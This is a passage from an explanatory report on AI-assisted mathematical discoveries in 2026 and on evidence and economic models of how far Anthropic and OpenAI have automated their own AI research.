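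Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one. That may be true, but asking them to look for a counterexample would have given them one of the most useful hints.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it, roughly as

2^k + t,

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit, though it should count for more when everybody expects a proof. If all the hints came to 10 bits, a solver without them would have about 1,000 possibilities to explore; with 40 bits, there would be about a trillion. Gowers guesses that this construction needed fairly short hints, and that the human solution of a related Erdős problem, about the number of different distances, needed much longer ones.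 He calls this wild speculation, but it is a useful way to compare creative steps by size.

The result has also been useful to other mathematicians. A paper from the same month, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), cites the nine mathematicians' version of the proof. Bloom thought the result taught people something about discrete geometry, though probably less than a proof of the conjecture would have.

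### How often models succeed

Laboratories usually announce their successes without saying how often they failed. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems at a cost of less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not reveal how many other problems it had tried.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more open test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved on his website, picking ones he considered important and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to submit its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

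Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on most of the unsolved problems all failed. This suggests that some problems are within a model's reach and others are not, and that a few more attempts rarely change the result. Three of the five solutions were proofs, so models can do more than find counterexamples, which Gowers had found easier to imagine a computer finding by luck.

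The test probably understates what models can prove, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. The model's original proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI.

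OpenAI released its solutions that month in a set of 722 manuscripts. According to Liu, an unreleased model wrote the manuscripts after attempting about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 families of results. If each family settles one problem, the success rate is about 9 percent, before allowing for errors. About half of the manuscripts had not been verified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that a checking agent, OSVerify, found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it examined. Liu helped develop OSVerify and so has an interest in this result. A mistake need not invalidate a theorem, but the unverified half needs checking.

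### What a formal check establishes

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. It cannot check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant to prove or disprove. For example, somebody might formalize a conjecture about positive whole numbers but forget to exclude zero. A model could then "disprove" it using zero as a counterexample, and Lean would accept the proof.

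The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread out very regularly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared both the statement and the proof correct. Experts had vetted the statement long before, two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

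The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, is less settled. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and found a flow that does. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that, according to OpenAI, this is enough to prove two of the statements in the Clay Institute's version of the problem. Liu objects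 that OpenAI has not solved the problem without a force, and notes that critics also dispute whether the Lean statement matches the informal one.

In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof for the version without the outside force, written with heavy use of AI. Part of the proof depends on a numerical calculation, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported a few days later that they had not yet released the certificate for it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet fully check the claimed proof. The version with the force has a formal proof, but its statement is in dispute.

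| Result in 2026 | What people contributed | State of checking in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Supplied the problem, then improved the written proof | Nine mathematicians confirmed it; a Lean version exists |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Chose the problem and organized the agents | Lean proof; critics dispute the formal statement |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | Two mathematicians worked with AI | Lean proof; numerical part unreleased |
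| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge chose the approach | Several independent checkers accepted it |

### Whether mathematics is a special case

Sceptics can argue that models combine known techniques under automatic checking, which would make mathematics an exception. There is fairly good evidence that models do combine known techniques. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster solved a related problem about fluids with significant help from AI, and Tao (2026) described their solution as completing an approach that two other mathematicians had developed.

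The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture produced its argument in one attempt, in ordinary language, and people checked it afterwards. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. Automatically checked problems may have helped in its training, but no program guided it towards the answer.

The rival view is that a construction experts missed for 80 years is creative by any test applied to people. This seems right for the unit distance problem. Mathematicians constantly combine known techniques, and nobody had a method for this problem beyond general advice like "try to generalize the best known example." Critics who say the combination was always within reach need to explain why Tsimerman, who had most of the pieces, did not find it. The model may have succeeded more through persistence and broad knowledge than through insight, but these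 also help human researchers.

It is harder to say how large a creative step models can take. In March, Tao told Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied either, the step was much larger than the one in May. But Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in those parts. Until people understand the proof, nobody can tell how new its ideas are. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also mentions a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI too.

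Mathematics suits models unusually well because problems are stated exactly, failed attempts harm nobody, and solving them requires no laboratory. OpenAI could attempt 4,000 problems and publish the few hundred solutions that seemed to work, but an employer could not accept an accountant who got only a tenth of the accounts right. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that models are reliable in ordinary work. It is better evidence that they can have good new ideas, because only their best attempts count.

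### Solving, posing and founding

A model solved Erdős's unit distance problem using number theory that mathematicians had taken generations to build. In all these cases, people also supplied the problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, pointed out that the best autonomous results came from working through long lists of problems, while a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity. Many people in his own area, algebraic geometry, work on long programmes of theory instead of single problems, and in May he thought AI had made minimal impact there so far. Gowers expects models to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions soon, but tests of research taste have so far given mixed results on how well models choose questions.

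Automatic checking also helps much less with this kind of work, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition was worth introducing.

Much AI research, such as reducing the time needed to train a small language model, resembles solving a posed problem, with a score in place of a proof. Gowers's measure also suits the field's history, because some major advances came from ideas that fit in a short hint, such as letting each block of a network pass its input along or removing the recurrence. The mathematical results therefore weaken the objection that agents could never find such ideas, and strengthen the case for automating even non-routine AI research.

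But a score is a weaker guide than a proof. It varies between runs, a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one, and testing many ideas on large models is expensive.

Deciding what to measure is closer to posing a problem than to solving one. Erdős needed only a sentence to say what would count as an answer, and Lean can check a proof against a formal version of that sentence. Nobody has defined general intelligence as exactly, so agents trying to build it would first need someone to choose a test, and a system could pass that test without having the ability it was meant to measure.

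## Automated research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models in the research that produces the next ones. Their records are the most direct evidence on claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, and also bear on claim C, that automating it would lead to general intelligence. But nearly all the figures come from the companies, which have a financial interest in looking good. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026.

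### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic thinks the true share is higher, because its tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

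An agent could write all the code while a person still chose the problem and interpreted the results, so the share of lines of code that agents write does not measure how much of the research they do.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research and engineering tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

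| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works without any human involvement | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing at AL0 | Less than 10% |

At AL3, the researcher in the learning-rate example might tell Claude to write the three schedules and start the six runs, then check each step. At AL4, she could ask it to find out why the loss had flattened early, then read its report in the afternoon. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require Claude itself to identify the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. So "leads" means Claude carries out most of a task that somebody else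 has chosen.

The index depends heavily on Claude's own judgment. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* explains that Anthropic sampled 20 percent of its activity each week in July and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

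The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the rise from 1 to 26 percent suggests. If "most of the task" meant 80 percent, a model that went from doing 75 percent of every task to doing 85 percent would raise the index from 0 to 100. Agents also take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools, and these could increase Claude's share without reducing anyone's work. Anthropic compared the tasks with those of January and found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people. This makes it less likely that researchers had moved on to unfamiliar work that the index didn't cover, but it does not rule out a growing number of such extra jobs for agents.

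### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark lists average speedups of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

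Anthropic warns against reading 52 as the speedup of real training, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting program is. A laboratory's own training code has far less waste to remove. More attempts don't necessarily produce more improvements. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares an agent to a robot picking the apples it can reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in March 2026 that agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. In their model, running the agent again does not produce a second week's worth, because the remaining improvements are beyond its ability.

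Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a harder task. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the agents had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with agents working in parallel. Anthropic scored the result as

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

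The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

People chose the problem and how to score it, so although Anthropic calls the project open-ended, it was closer to Karpathy's autoresearch with a more interesting score. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which is more than tuning. Their methods did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and an agent guided only by this score was not rewarded for finding methods that would.

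OpenAI's main claim, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is that by its own measurements it has built an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities." *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't distinguish minor help, such as supplying a missing password, from rescuing an agent from a bad idea.

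### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment during research. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. For each one, it showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, chose the better of the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

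Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen poorly, the test favours the models. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a share w of a researcher's decisions are poor ones, a model with these win rates would do better overall only if

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.50,

which requires w to exceed about 68 percent. Few researchers are that bad. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, especially if it can tell when the researcher is about to make a mistake. But in April 2026 it would have been a poor replacement for her.

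### How much faster the research has become

None of these measures shows how much faster the models are improving, which is what matters most to forecasters. As of September 2026, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing its tests) gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times.

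In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam also looked for signs of acceleration and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If agents were taking over research as fast as the automation figures suggest, one might expect clear progress on such tasks.

The best evidence so far appeared on 5 November. METR, which measures agents' time horizons, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence for this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times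 as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result contradicts Anthropic's September finding less than it seems to. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made the pace about 1.8 times as fast, still slightly less than double.

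METR also had data that outsiders lacked. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that including new unreleased models raised the estimate above the 1.7 times that Anthropic gave in its Haiku 5.5 system card. thezvi accepts that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. But METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings do not refute Naam's reading of OpenAI's tasks.

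Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence.

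The estimate could be wrong in either direction even if METR read the data correctly. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where models may be improving unusually fast, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, the most capable models had been in use for only a few weeks. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

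Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a similar concern earlier in the year. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

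Anthropic's speedup seems to have come mainly from AI assisting people rather than contributing on its own, according to what its staff told METR. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) had argued that how well AI does research on its own is weak evidence of how fast a laboratory is accelerating. A company can train models to write code, monitor experiments and spot anomalies in the data, which saves researchers time without replacing them. Agents that fail a shadow evaluation can therefore still help double a laboratory's pace.

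### Amdahl's law

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be real. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes how the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If a share f of the work runs s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total speedup is

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose a project takes ten days: five for writing code and analysing results, four for training runs, and one for deciding what to do. If agents do the coding and analysis 100 times as fast, that work shrinks from five 24-hour days to about an hour. The project still takes just over five days, so it is only about twice as fast overall.

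| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the employees' estimate of a twelvefold speedup were right, the speedup would need to apply to only about 55 percent of the work for the company as a whole to move twice as fast. Most of the rest could be waiting for experiments, reviewing code, or deciding what to work on.

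Anthropic's automation index fits this pattern too. Suppose its percentages measure shares of working time, though they may not. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads ran 100 times as fast and nothing else changed, research would speed up by a factor of about 1.35. If Claude also made the 64 percent on which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 1.9. The 1.5 figure is invented, but it shows that modest help with most of the work can add more to the overall speedup than near-complete automation of a quarter of it.

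Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code, and it introduced an automated reviewer. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. Researchers also have many more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so more of the remaining work is choosing between them.

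### Replacing judgment with more routine work

The law has an important limitation for research, because it treats the slow steps as fixed. A laboratory may be able to get by with less judgment if it can run many more experiments, or with fewer experiments if agents think harder about each one. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r).

Here Y is research output, L is routine research labour, which agents can supply, and K is the scarce input, either creative judgment or computing power. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much K matters at the start. The parameter r equals 1 − 1/σ, using the earlier σ. At r = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and as r becomes very negative, adding more of one is useless without more of the other.

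With a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1, the formula simplifies to

Y = 2L / (L + 1).

One unit of routine labour produces an output of 1, ten units produce 1.8, and unlimited labour produces only 2. Amdahl's law is the same formula with r = −1, K = 1, a = 1 − f and L = s. The law therefore fixes the degree of substitution, and other values of r give very different results.

| r | Output with L = 10 | Output with L = 100 | Limit as L grows |
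|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 3.2 | 10 | None at 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The first row corresponds to Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software production. If research resembled software production in this respect, a hundred times as much routine labour would raise output by a quarter. But if r were −0.1, the limit on output would be about 1,000 times its current level. A limit that high would make little practical difference for years, so how far r is below zero matters more than whether it is below zero.

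Nobody knows the right value for AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, but their two models gave conflicting results. In one, the inputs were easy to substitute. In the other, which accounted for the need for experiments to keep up with the growing size of leading AI models, they were strong complements, meaning that more of one was of little use without more of the other.

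METR's findings are some evidence against the more pessimistic answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and it saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, and Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public report.

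Which input is scarce also matters. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power grows about 1.5 times a year from better hardware and 2.5 times from higher spending, or nearly fourfold together. In the example with r = −1, quadrupling K raises the limit on output from 2 to 8. No comparable trend adds experienced researchers with good judgment, so if judgment is scarce, the limit rises only when models acquire some of it.

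Replacing judgment with experiments also uses more computing power, as in the earlier search through one-line edits. A company with unlimited agents could therefore get around a lack of judgment but then be limited by computing power.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A laboratory can move faster without starting a runaway process. For example, its pace may depend on buying more chips every year, in which case it would slow down if the money ran out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing.

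Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how easy it is to find the next improvement, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Call the current efficiency of algorithms A, the improvements made each year Ȧ, and AI capability C. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1,

where ε(Y, X) is the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1 percent. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI adds another 0.4. If algorithms became twice as efficient, yearly improvements would then grow by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Because that is less than double, the improvements would be smaller relative to what the laboratory already had, and growth would slow down.

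In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, so these industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. The question is whether the loop through AI is strong enough to bring the total up to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. From engineers' reported gains, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at 9 percent per point, compared with about 4.0 at 15 percent.

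This estimate came out in September, before METR's report, but it doesn't conflict with a doubling of the pace, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing and the 15 percent threshold applies to progress with constant inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the 9 percent figure has been rising lately, and that their data are too poor to rule out its passing the threshold soon. The figure relies on reported gains, which METR considers unreliable, so the true figure could also be lower.

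Their model also implies that full automation would not necessarily produce runaway progress. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find, the process slows down even with no people involved. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Forecasts of research without people

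In May 2026, Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, gave a probability of more than 60 percent that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thought a small model might do this within a year or two, while leading models would take longer because they are expensive and many exceptionally capable people work on them. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found near-complete automation plausible by the end of 2027.

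Todd's extrapolation is the weakest of these because it starts from so few measurements. The step from AL4 to AL5 may also be harder than the step before it, because full autonomy includes deciding which tasks are worth doing, as well as leading them. Clark's forecast does not depend on the index, which Anthropic published four months later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the shadow evaluations, expect agents to speed up narrow, verifiable work such as making AI systems more efficient. They do not think this will lead to explosive progress, because open-ended research may remain a bottleneck, and removing that bottleneck could expose others. They argue that even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that suit AI would increase the overall pace only slightly if many bottlenecks remain.

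Clark, Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that agents can supply a great deal of routine work (L). They mainly disagree about r, which measures how well routine work can substitute for creative judgment (K). Clark thinks AI can advance without radical new ideas, which requires routine work to be a fairly good substitute for judgment, so r cannot be far below zero. Narayanan and Kapoor are right only if r is clearly negative and models are slow to develop judgment of their own. Clark is also more optimistic about models' judgment, since he expects they may become creative enough to propose new directions as developers continue to scale them.

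Anthropic argues that its pace would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste. This argument also depends on r. Anthropic says that setting the direction takes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5 percent and r were −1, automating everything else would make research at most 20 times as fast. The pace could keep compounding beyond that only if more experiments made up for the missing judgment, or if people became better at directing them.

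For claim C, the kind of improvement matters as much as its speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities from narrow ones, such as skill at optimizing the benchmarks used in AI research. Agents could make training programs faster, use the savings to train better optimizers, and repeat the process without making a model much better at unfamiliar work. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that more computing power and data cannot give a model the judgment of a great researcher. In that case, it says, further progress might require a replacement for the transformer, and a laboratory working twice as fast on transformers would not necessarily find one sooner.
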